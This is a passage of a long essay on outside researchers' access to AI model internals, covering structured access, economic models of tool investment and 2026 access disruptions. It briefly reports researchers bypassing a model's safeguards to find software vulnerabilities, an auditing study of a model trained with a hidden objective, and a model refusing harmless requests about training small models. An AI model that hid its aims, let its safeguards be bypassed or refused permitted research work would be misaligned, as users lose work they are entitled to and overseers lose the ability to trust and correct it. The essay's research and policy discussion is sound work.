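OpenAI has already let three people examine very sensitive material in secure rooms, and it was satisfied with what they published. But the work took a lot of researchers' time on both sides, and it covered only one incident. Interpretability projects often last months, and few university researchers could spend that long in a company's office.

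Remote queries would suit them better. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. Auditors would write their code using a mock version of the system, and the company would then run it on the real one. For a lie-detecting probe, a researcher could submit labelled statements and receive only the probe's accuracy. For activation patching, the company could return a map of where patching changed the answer, although this would reveal how many layers the model has.

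Sparse autoencoders are much harder to support through such a service. Saving a layer's 10,000 activations for each of a billion tokens, at two bytes per activation, takes 20 terabytes, and no company is likely to send that much data to outsiders. The autoencoder could stay on the company's servers, but interpreting its features takes many rounds of reading and testing, which would be very slow if staff had to approve each test.

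Technical protections such as secure enclaves also have limits. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where one party can run code on another's data without either party seeing everything. Charnock and colleagues note that current versions need all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

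Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies save staff time by appointing a liaison and adopting standard terms, so that they don't renegotiate every project. This should reduce the paperwork, but companies will still need the engineers who know where the data is. At OpenAI, the investigators depended on such people to assemble and explain the transcripts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The investigators at OpenAI had to use AI similarly, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and produced work that was difficult to check. AI summaries may help an auditor decide where to look, but they are a poor basis for conclusions in which the company has an interest.

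The objections are much stronger against some requests than others. Unlimited access to gradients could help someone copy a model. The case against sharing word probabilities is weaker, since OpenAI has offered them before, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide all of level 2 today. Probe readings computed on the developer's own servers would probably reveal less than word probabilities do. When a developer refuses even these to a few vetted researchers, limited staff time or a reluctance to let outsiders find something embarrassing is a more convincing explanation than security.

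### Studying a model and using one

Access to study a model is different from access to use it. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the main model they were studying, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a research assistant. The company also raised their usage limit tenfold over the three visits and turned off cybersecurity filters that had been blocking their analysis.

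When GPT-5.6 was released, only people approved by the White House could use it for the time being, according to *GPT-5.6* by the AI commentator thezvi. METR had already tested the model, but most outside researchers could neither study nor use it.

In July 2026, AI safety researchers debated whether the gap between people inside and outside the leading companies would widen. Some argued that it would, because employees can use a new model months before the public, usually without the public version's safeguards. Employees can also fine-tune the model for their own work, and they don't pay the market price. A delay of a few months matters little while models improve slowly, but if AI speeds up research, the same delay could leave outside safety groups far behind the companies they are trying to check.

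The most worrying version of the argument was that companies might soon stop selling their best models. Some researchers doubted this because the companies' revenue depends on selling better models. Others replied that companies could keep improving and selling smaller or older ones. So far the doubters have been closer to the truth, since Anthropic has continued to release stronger models to the public, most recently Claude Fable 5.2. But Epoch AI's warning that developers sometimes hold back their most capable models still applies.

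Researchers also disagreed about whether safeguards would get in the way of legitimate research. Some thought this would rarely happen. Others said it already did, and described Anthropic's Fable refusing harmless requests about training small experimental models. Another researcher had used Fable for a long session of interpretability work on GPT-2 and Pythia without any refusals, so the problem may depend on the wording of a request or on what came earlier in the conversation.

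Most of this debate was about using models as assistants. A stronger assistant would help outsiders write code and analyse results faster. An interpretability researcher could use Claude to study Llama in less time, but wouldn't learn what happens inside Claude by doing so. Some replies stressed that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as fine-tuning, internals and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer, and that these matter about as much as access to a good assistant.

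One reply gave a reason to be more hopeful about outsiders' access to internals. As models become more valuable and more dangerous, companies will want to protect them from their own employees too. That would motivate them to build interfaces that let staff fine-tune a model or run experiments on it without being able to copy it. If a company chose to, it could then give a few outsiders accounts with little effort and little added risk compared with the accounts employees already hold.

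## A model of investment in interpretability tools when access may end

A developer can close an outsider's account, or publish one model's weights and keep the next model private. Research groups therefore have to decide how much to build for a model before they know how long it will be worth studying. Some of the tools they build, including most sparse autoencoders, fit only that model. Economists have studied similar decisions for decades, mostly about factories and suppliers, and their theory gives some predictions about interpretability tools. The numbers in the examples are invented and could stand for weeks of work or thousands of dollars, since nobody has measured the real values.

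### How long a tool has to last

Suppose a tool for one model family costs 100 to build and yields research worth 30 a year, starting at once. Later benefits count for a little less, so the group multiplies each one by a discount factor of 0.95 for every year of delay. Each year there is also a chance *p* that the family stops being worth studying, after which the tool yields nothing. The first year brings 30, the second brings 30 × 0.95(1 − *p*) on average, and each later year shrinks by the same factor. The total is

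*V* = 30 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.05, the tool lasts 20 years on average and is worth about 308, three times its cost. If *p* is 0.4, it lasts two and a half years on average and is worth about 70, so the group shouldn't build it. The tool breaks even when *p* is about 0.26.

Some tools are worth building even when the risk is high. At *p* = 0.4, a tool that yielded 50 a year would be worth 116, which is still more than it would cost. The theory predicts that groups facing this risk will prefer cheap tools that produce results quickly, such as probes, to expensive ones that produce them slowly.

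### The value of waiting

A group can also postpone the decision. Suppose the tool costs 100 and yields 20 this year, and from next year it will be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal probability. This could happen if the developer is about to announce whether it will open its next model.

- Building now is worth −100 + 20 + 0.95 × (½ × 200) = 15.
- Waiting a year is worth 0.95 × ½ × (200 − 100) = 47.5.

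Building now would produce a net gain, yet waiting is worth three times as much. The group that waits loses this year's 20, but it spends the 100 only if the news is good. Economists call this advantage option value. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* sets out the theory and stresses that companies usually can't undo an investment and that the uncertainty around it never fully goes away.

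Waiting is better here only if both conditions hold. If the group could reuse more than about 68 of its 100 on another model family after bad news, building now would be better. The group must also expect to learn something by waiting. In the first example, the risk is the same every year, so a group that waits learns little. At *p* = 0.05, building at once is worth 208 after costs, while waiting a year is worth 187.

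Such news can come within months. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. A group deciding then whether to build tools for Meta's new models would have learned a lot by waiting six months for Muse Spark Open, but it still wouldn't have known whether Meta would release the next model openly.

Groups can also start small. In a paper on how much capacity a company should build, Pindyck found that even moderate uncertainty makes the best capacity much smaller than it would be if the investment were reversible. An interpretability group might train a sparse autoencoder on one layer first and cover the rest of the model only if the model family continues.

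The example leaves out some reasons for researchers to hurry. The first group to publish a finding gets most of the credit, and a doctoral student can't wait long for a developer to decide. If including these reasons raised the first year's benefit from 20 to more than 52.5, building now would be the better choice.

### Depending on someone else's goodwill

So far, access has ended by chance, but whoever ends it may gain from doing so. Che and Sákovics (2006), in *The Hold-up Problem*, describe hold-up as occurring when one party makes an investment and a trading partner can then take some of the return. The investment must be specific to the relationship, so that it is worth less elsewhere.

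Suppose a group can spend 100 to build a tool that works only through one developer's research service, and the results would be worth 150 to the group. Once the group has spent the 100, the developer can demand new terms, such as a higher fee or a say over what the group publishes. If the group loses half of the 150 under the new terms, it is left with 75, a net loss of 25. A group that expects this won't build the tool, even though the results would be worth more than the cost.

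The obvious remedy is a contract signed in advance, but no contract covers everything. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart analyses who holds the "residual control rights", the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open. A licence for open weights settles what people may do with the existing model but leaves the developer to decide whether to release another.

In later work, Che and Sákovics single out investments that are harder to protect because they are both specific to one relationship and impossible to verify, such as effort. The months a researcher spends learning one model's quirks fit this description well. A contract could refund the researcher's computing costs but could hardly compensate for those months of learning.

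Hold-up describes structured access better than it describes open release. When Meta stopped opening its models, it wasn't trying to extract anything from researchers who had built tools for Llama, and it couldn't have charged them for weights they already had. They depended on Meta's goodwill for the next model, but Meta gained nothing from their losing access to it.

The risk of hold-up need not prevent investment. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let two sides keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that underinvestment can disappear if both are patient enough. A developer and an outside group that expect to work together for years might approach this outcome, with the group building its tools a little at a time. But the result assumes that both sides want a deal, and many developers seem to have little interest in making one with outside interpretability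 researchers.

### Four developers and one decision

A group can protect itself against losing access by building a portable tool that works on models from several developers. Suppose that four developers publish strong models and that each stops publishing them with probability 0.3. The chance that all four stop is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or less than 1 per cent, if they decide independently, but it is 0.3 if one decision determines what all four do.

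To see how this affects investment, suppose the portable tool costs 200 and yields 20 a year, since it takes more work to build and fits each model less well. The developers decide afresh each year, and the tool becomes worthless in the first year when all four stop. In the middle row of the table, there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared decision to stop. Otherwise the developers decide separately, and each one's overall chance of stopping remains 0.3.

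| How the developers decide | Yearly chance that all four stop | Value of a portable tool that costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.008 | 347 |
| Separately, with a 10% chance of a shared decision | 0.102 | 136 |
| One decision for all four | 0.3 | 60 |

A tool for a single model family would be worth about 90 at the same risk, less than its cost of 100. The portable tool is an excellent investment if the developers decide separately, but even a small chance of a shared decision makes it a bad one. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how secure access is unless one also knows what could lead several of them to end access together.

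The Chinese government is the clearest candidate for ending access, because most developers of open-weight models near the frontier are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba has published a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion, so a successor of that size would need a licence under the proposal.

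The proposal is mild in its current form. *Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised automatic licences for open-source releases, issued more or less on application. Access through an API would need no licence, so a Chinese company would have slightly less paperwork when selling foreigners access to a very large model than when giving away the weights.

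The ministry could later make the automatic licence harder to get. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is "making clear that it can" close off its open models, though it isn't doing so now. According to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

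Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He points out that in July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also demanded security and controllability. This uncertainty is enough to affect investment, because in the table a 10 per cent chance of losing access already causes most of the drop in investment.

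One developer's release decisions can also affect another's without government involvement. Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model needs separate approvals for use on the company's servers and for release as open weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. If the purpose is to measure how much danger a release would add, DeepSeek could more easily release a model openly when a competitor had just done so with a similar one. If competitors stopped releasing open models, each new DeepSeek model would be further ahead of other open models, and the company would have more reason to withhold it.

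### Where the argument is weak

Nobody can take back published weights, and the Chinese proposal exempts technology that companies have already released as open source. The risk for researchers is therefore that the models they already have will become obsolete as newer ones behave in ways the old ones don't.

Suppose that when a developer stops opening models, the tool's yield drops from 30 a year to 10 and stays there. The 10 a year that continues for ever is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200. With *p* at 0.4, the other 20 a year adds about 47. The tool is then worth about 247 instead of 70, so the group should build it.

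Whether the tool would keep a third of its value depends on the research. GPT-2 is still useful for testing a method or studying a simple mechanism, but a group studying how models recognise tests or conceal their aims may find a three-year-old model nearly useless. That group's position is closer to the first example, in which the tool's value falls to zero.

Open releases also make tools obsolete. When Alibaba publishes a better Qwen, researchers move to it and stop using tools trained on the old one. If Alibaba stopped releasing models openly, the last open Qwen might remain the best available for years, and tools for it would stay useful longer. The chance *p* therefore includes both the risk of losing access and the risk that a newer model makes the tools obsolete. More openness reduces the first risk but increases the second.

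Uncertainty should favour portable tools over tools for one model family. If each of four independent developers has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, the single-family tool is worth 208 after costs and the portable one 200, which is a small difference. At 30 per cent, the single-family tool loses 10 and the portable one gains 147. But a portable tool gives its builder little protection if the few developers of suitable models all withdraw. *Market-induced Asset Specificity* notes that contract suppliers often feel vulnerable to hold-up even when their investments are generic.

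Developers that study their own models don't risk losing access. Their tools can become obsolete too, but they know which model is coming next and can prepare for it.

Economists would expect such investors to do more of the work. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains Oliver Williamson's reasoning that someone may be willing to make an investment only inside the firm if it would be worth much less elsewhere. Uncertain access could therefore move interpretability research to companies that decide what their employees may publish, without changing the total amount of research.

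### Four predictions

If researchers and funders expect access to become less secure and respond roughly as assumed in the theory, four changes should follow. Each could also have other causes, so the most useful comparisons are between model families and between periods.

1. Groups will build fewer expensive tools that fit only one family. The fall should be steepest for families whose developers have become unpredictable, such as Meta's, and small for old models that people study for their simplicity. If groups build as many large sets of sparse autoencoders for unpredictable families as for dependable ones, the prediction is wrong.

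2. A larger share of new tools will work on many families. Portable software saves effort even when access is secure, so the timing matters: the share should rise faster after a developer closes its models or a government threatens restrictions.

3. Public bodies and philanthropists will pay for a larger share of tools that outsiders can use. A company that captures a third of a tool's benefit, 10 a year instead of 30, will build it only if *p* is below about 0.05. A funder that counts everyone's benefit will pay for it up to 0.26. Between those values, the tool depends on funders who don't need to profit from it. Above them, even these funders should stop, so the prediction concerns their share and not the amount they spend.

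4. Work on advanced models will shift into the companies that train them. Papers about the internals of near-frontier models should increasingly come from developers' staff, and researchers should move from universities to developers more often than the other way. High salaries would draw people in the same direction. If access is part of the reason, the shift should be stronger among researchers who need the newest models than among those who can work on old ones.

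## Where investment in interpretability tools has gone

The four predictions describe how researchers and funders would respond if access became less secure. Access did become less secure in 2026, partly because Meta kept Muse Spark closed and partly because governments began to intervene. Comparing tool building before and after these events is one way to check the theory, although work on most of the large tools began before them.

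### Government decisions about access in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

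Interpretability researchers outside Anthropic lost little, since they couldn't see either model's internals. Those who used Fable as an assistant had to work without it for 19 days. But the order also covered foreign nationals on the company's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Any of them who were studying the two models would have had to stop, so even working for the developer doesn't guarantee a researcher access.

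In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, US officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report. Parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). On 24 July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the government seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies.

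After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration decided to focus on making American models more competitive. It defended open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its August AI framework took a hands-off approach to open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports. The Council on Foreign Relations noted during the debate that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. Officials worried about Chinese models, most of which have open weights.

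The cloud ban might have caused researchers the most trouble of the options officials considered, because few universities own enough hardware to run Kimi K3 and many would have to rent it. The ban would have stopped them only if renting out machines to run Kimi counted as doing business with Moonshot. A group deciding in late July whether to build tools for Kimi had a good reason to wait, since the government's position became clearer within weeks.

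In November, BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for shipping such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

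Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One of the people said that American companies' better safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and that the US chip rule could push it into 2027. These forecasts come from people close to the companies and were made when the rule was only a week old.

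If developers released open-weight models more slowly, interpretability tools built for Kimi would stay in use longer. But open-weight models would also fall further behind closed ones, so studying them might teach researchers less about the most capable systems.

### One model shared by many researchers

The best-known example of the portable tools that builders are predicted to favour is NNsight, a free software library, together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service that runs NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. Researchers write an experiment in PyTorch, the software most of them already use for neural networks. NNsight records the steps as a graph, with arrows showing which result feeds into which operation, and runs them only once the graph is complete.

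Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example using Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment changes three numbers inside layer 16, which inverts the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". Its graph has four steps:

1. Read the numbers that enter one part of layer 16 at the last token.
2. Set three of them to 10.
3. Put them back and let the model finish its computation.
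4. Save the final scores for the next token.

The graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can read layer 5 and use the result to change layer 20, but it can't use layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file if the researcher adds one setting to the code. NDIF keeps the model loaded and runs the graph alongside other researchers' experiments. If the model is spread over many chips, each chip receives the whole graph and applies it to its share of the weights. NDIF returns only the results the researcher chose to save. On an ordinary university supercomputer, each group would have to load its own copy of the model, which for Llama 3.1 405B means 810 gigabytes of weights.

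Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues intended the system to answer Bucknall and Trager's call for structured access. A closed developer running similar software would have to restrict what a graph can save, because otherwise a researcher could copy the weights.

NDIF depends on public money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build it. NSF commits the money in stages and had committed $6,191,643 by October 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start, according to HigherGov, which tracks US government spending. NDIF also uses DeltaAI, a computing cluster that NSF supports, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Researchers who use NDIF therefore rely less on their own budgets but more on one public funder.

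The service also depends on what developers release. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* featured Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J among its language models. Llama 3.1 405B was almost two years old and GPT-J was almost five. Researchers could also ask NDIF to load other open models, including checkpoints from training.

### The European pilot

Europe had supercomputers but no comparable service, so a group in Germany built a small one that runs the same software. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on its pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the organisers chose 16 from seven European countries. The participants shared eight graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

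| Main models in the pilot | Weights | Cards used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71 billion | 5 |

The software couldn't put two models on one card, so GPT-2 small occupied a whole card even though it needs only about a quarter of a gigabyte. Models that ran across several cards sometimes crashed, and downloading activations took a long time. Even so, daily requests rose from a handful in May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. Participants used the service most for activation patching and the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

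The demand suggests that a lack of hardware holds some researchers back. It doesn't show how many, because the organisers chose people who needed a lot of computing power. The pilot also helped only with models of up to about 70 billion weights, which are far smaller than the best open-weight models.

Heithoff and colleagues ran the pilot within a master's programme, and a partner university lent them hardware without a formal agreement. According to the theory of investment, it makes sense to start small like this when the future is uncertain. But a group with little money would start small even if it were sure of future access, so the pilot is weak evidence that researchers follow the theory.

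### How portable the newer software is

TransformerLens, the library that many earlier studies used, needs separate support for each model design. Newer software is designed to avoid this. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) combines NNsight with the nnterp library, which gives the parts of different model families the same names. A researcher lists the steps of an experiment, such as recording activations, finding the parts that matter and altering them, and MURANO passes the results from one step to the next. Several of the steps can identify an attention head by the same address, which consists of its layer and number.

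MURANO is portable only across the model designs that nnterp covers, and some addresses still differ between model families. Bayat Makou and colleagues demonstrated it on GPT-2 small, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B, all released in 2024 or earlier, but didn't test how many models it works on.

One demonstration involved finding a feature that responds to the word "California" and using it to change what Gemma writes. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder that Google had already trained for Gemma 2. The software can work with another model family, but to repeat the experiment on Kimi, someone would first have to train an autoencoder for it.

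Bayat Makou and colleagues say they built MURANO because researchers waste effort converting one library's output for use in another. NNsight's designers wanted to make large models cheaper and easier to run, and they began when Meta was still the leading advocate of open weights. Although MURANO's release in August 2026, four months after Meta closed Muse Spark, fits the prediction about portable tools, such tools might have become common even if every developer had promised to keep releasing its models.

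### Autoencoders for Gemma and Llama

The sparse autoencoders that MURANO used come from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in July 2024 for its own Gemma 2 models. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders and covers every layer of the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight models. Google trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and Google saved about 22,500 terabytes of activations.

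Storing that much data would cost about $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month. Google presumably pays less on its own machines, but few universities could afford even a fraction of this. After Google published the results, anyone with a single graphics card could use them.

In December 2025, Google published Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google had to redo most of the work from the first Gemma Scope, and the new project stored about 110 petabytes of data. By 2026, Google had also released Gemma 4.

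Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, came from outside Meta. Researchers led by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published its 256 autoencoders in October 2024, three months after Zuckerberg's essay in favour of openness. Their choice of Llama fits the first prediction, since its developer seemed dependable. But Llama was also the most popular model family at the time, and that alone would have been enough reason to choose it.

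The tools for Llama have kept some of their value since Meta changed course. The 2026 auditing experiments in *AuditBench*, for instance, used a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024.

### Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words

Closed developers also publish tools for open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described the tool that Anthropic had used to look for unspoken thoughts in Claude before releasing new versions. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone.

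Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations *ĥ* are close to the originals *h*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average list of activations. A score of 0 means the text was no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the average squared distance is 0.3 for the rebuilt activations and 1 for the guess, the score is 0.7. The versions in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

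The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contain false details. For example, the description of a passage about a historical dynasty might include a particular king whom the passage doesn't name. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

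The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. As Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the description at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had identified part of the plan, though imperfectly.

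In another test, AI agents investigated the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had built with a hidden objective for their auditing game. Agents with the new tool found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data, so this result is clearer evidence than the original game that examining a model's internals is useful.

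Anthropic published the training code and finished versions of the tool for several popular open models. The code can be used on other models, but each finished version fits only one layer of one model. Training a new version is expensive because it means training a full copy of the model and a second copy that stops at the chosen layer. For a model with 70 billion weights and a layer two-thirds of the way through, that comes to roughly 117 billion weights. Following the recipe exactly also requires Claude Opus 4.5 to write the summaries, and Anthropic can withdraw that model at any time.

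Anthropic publishes versions of its method for open models, so outsiders can test and improve it, but only Anthropic's staff can apply it to Claude. This division of labour fits the prediction that work on advanced models will move into companies, though the arrangement dates back at least to Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

### Private, public and philanthropic money

The largest sums have gone to Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software and research and signed the July letter. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. Together, the two rounds are about 22 times the size of NDIF's grant. Goodfire has worked mainly on models whose weights it can obtain, such as Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Evo 2, a fully open model of DNA.

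Investment in Goodfire is consistent with the prediction that public bodies and philanthropists will pay for a larger share of tools, because the prediction concerns tools that outsiders can use. Goodfire has published some sparse autoencoders, but much of its investors' money pays for staff and for work that only its customers will see. Its business also depends less on developers' decisions than a university project on the newest Llama would, because a customer can hire Goodfire to study a model the customer already owns.

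Google paid for Gemma Scope, and Anthropic paid for the natural language autoencoders. So far, companies seem to have paid for most of the expensive tools that outsiders can use, while public money has mainly gone to access to computing power. A company can recover the cost of a tool in ways the theory left out, such as by using it on its own closed models or attracting researchers who want to publish.

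Philanthropic and government funders have invited applications too. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, called for proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That July the British government's AISI opened a £15 million fund for alignment research. Both calls covered interpretability among many other subjects, so the totals don't show how much went to tools. Both also came before the events of 2026, so they can't have been a response to them.

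### Training a model instead of waiting for one

Some researchers think relying on anyone else's weights is a mistake. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) cite the 12 June order as an example of how quickly an organisation can lose access to a closed model. They think the problem remains with open-weight models, because a developer may keep its next model private or change the licence.

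An organisation can keep the old weights and train them further, but it can't rebuild the model with different data or another design unless the developer has published the training data and methods. An organisation whose plans depend on a steady supply of better models may reach what Lin and colleagues call a "dead end".

Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada propose "fully open and sovereign" models. A model qualifies only if the public can obtain every dataset, program and earlier model that went into it, so that someone else could train it again. They tested the idea on a small scale by training a language model from scratch on a public collection of text, then teaching it to rank search results using public judgements of relevance. The resulting Gaggle models are competitive with search models based on open weights, and most of the experiments needed only a handful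 of graphics cards.

The dead end is a bigger problem for a company that sells search software than for an interpretability group. The company needs better models to keep its customers, while the group can keep learning from an old one. Lin and colleagues also argue, more directly for interpretability, that researchers need to know what was in the training data to tell whether a model memorised a fact or worked it out from other facts. Open weights don't reveal that data, even if the developer keeps releasing them.

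Training small models doesn't help a researcher who wants to study deception or long-term planning. Lin and colleagues accept that a university can't compete with the leading companies across the full range of abilities, and Gaggle only ranks documents. They also point out that publishing everything doesn't give other people the means to use it. A university could download all of Olmo's training data and still be unable to pay to train Olmo again. Researchers who use fully open models therefore depend on computing power instead of a developer's goodwill, though funders can at least buy computing power.

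Anthropic, on the other side of the June order, also complained about uncertainty and asked the government for a lasting, transparent process that would give cyber defenders and others "the certainty they need about access to powerful models". It meant people who use its models, but an outside researcher could ask Anthropic for the same certainty about access to a model's internals.

### Access, cost or doubts about the methods

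None of these works measures how uncertainty about access affects investment in tools. The groups mention access when explaining their choices, but they usually mention computing costs too. Heithoff and colleagues, for example, say that closed models make mechanistic research practically infeasible and that universities often can't afford to run open ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues blame engineering and infrastructure as well as companies' secrecy.

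Investors may also hold back because they doubt the methods. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches can address failures that behavioural tests miss. Their survey describes several problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, several may duplicate one another, and retraining from a different random starting point can produce a different set. The survey also lists diverting money and talent from other safety work as a risk of interpretability research.

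A demonstration in *MURANO* shows how hard results can be to interpret. Given an unfinished sentence in which John gives a drink to someone at the store, GPT-2 small correctly adds "Mary". Earlier research had found three attention heads that copy the name into the answer. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with average values, the model's preference for the right name hardly changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. The earlier research also found backup heads that take over when the main ones fail, which may explain the result. But an investor could reasonably wonder how much practical control such findings provide.

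Google provides the clearest evidence that doubts about a tool's usefulness can be enough to reduce investment in it. Its interpretability researchers run no risk of losing access to Gemma, but in March 2025 they announced that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. If a university group had made the same decision about Llama that month, an observer might have attributed it to Meta's unpredictability.

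Comparing model families could separate the causes. High computing costs discourage work on all large models, and doubts about sparse autoencoders should discourage their use on every family. Only uncertainty about access should discourage work on some developers' models more than on others of similar size.

Two recent models, Meta's Muse Glimmer and the smaller open version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, would make a good test of whether uncertainty about future open releases discourages outside groups from building tools. The models are similar in size and have the same licence, but Meta has been much less consistent about open releases. If outside groups build far fewer tools for Muse Glimmer, uncertainty may be part of the reason. Researchers would first have to allow for Qwen's greater popularity and the tools that already existed for earlier Qwen models. Some groups may also regard the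 Chinese government as a greater risk to future releases than Meta's changes of mind.
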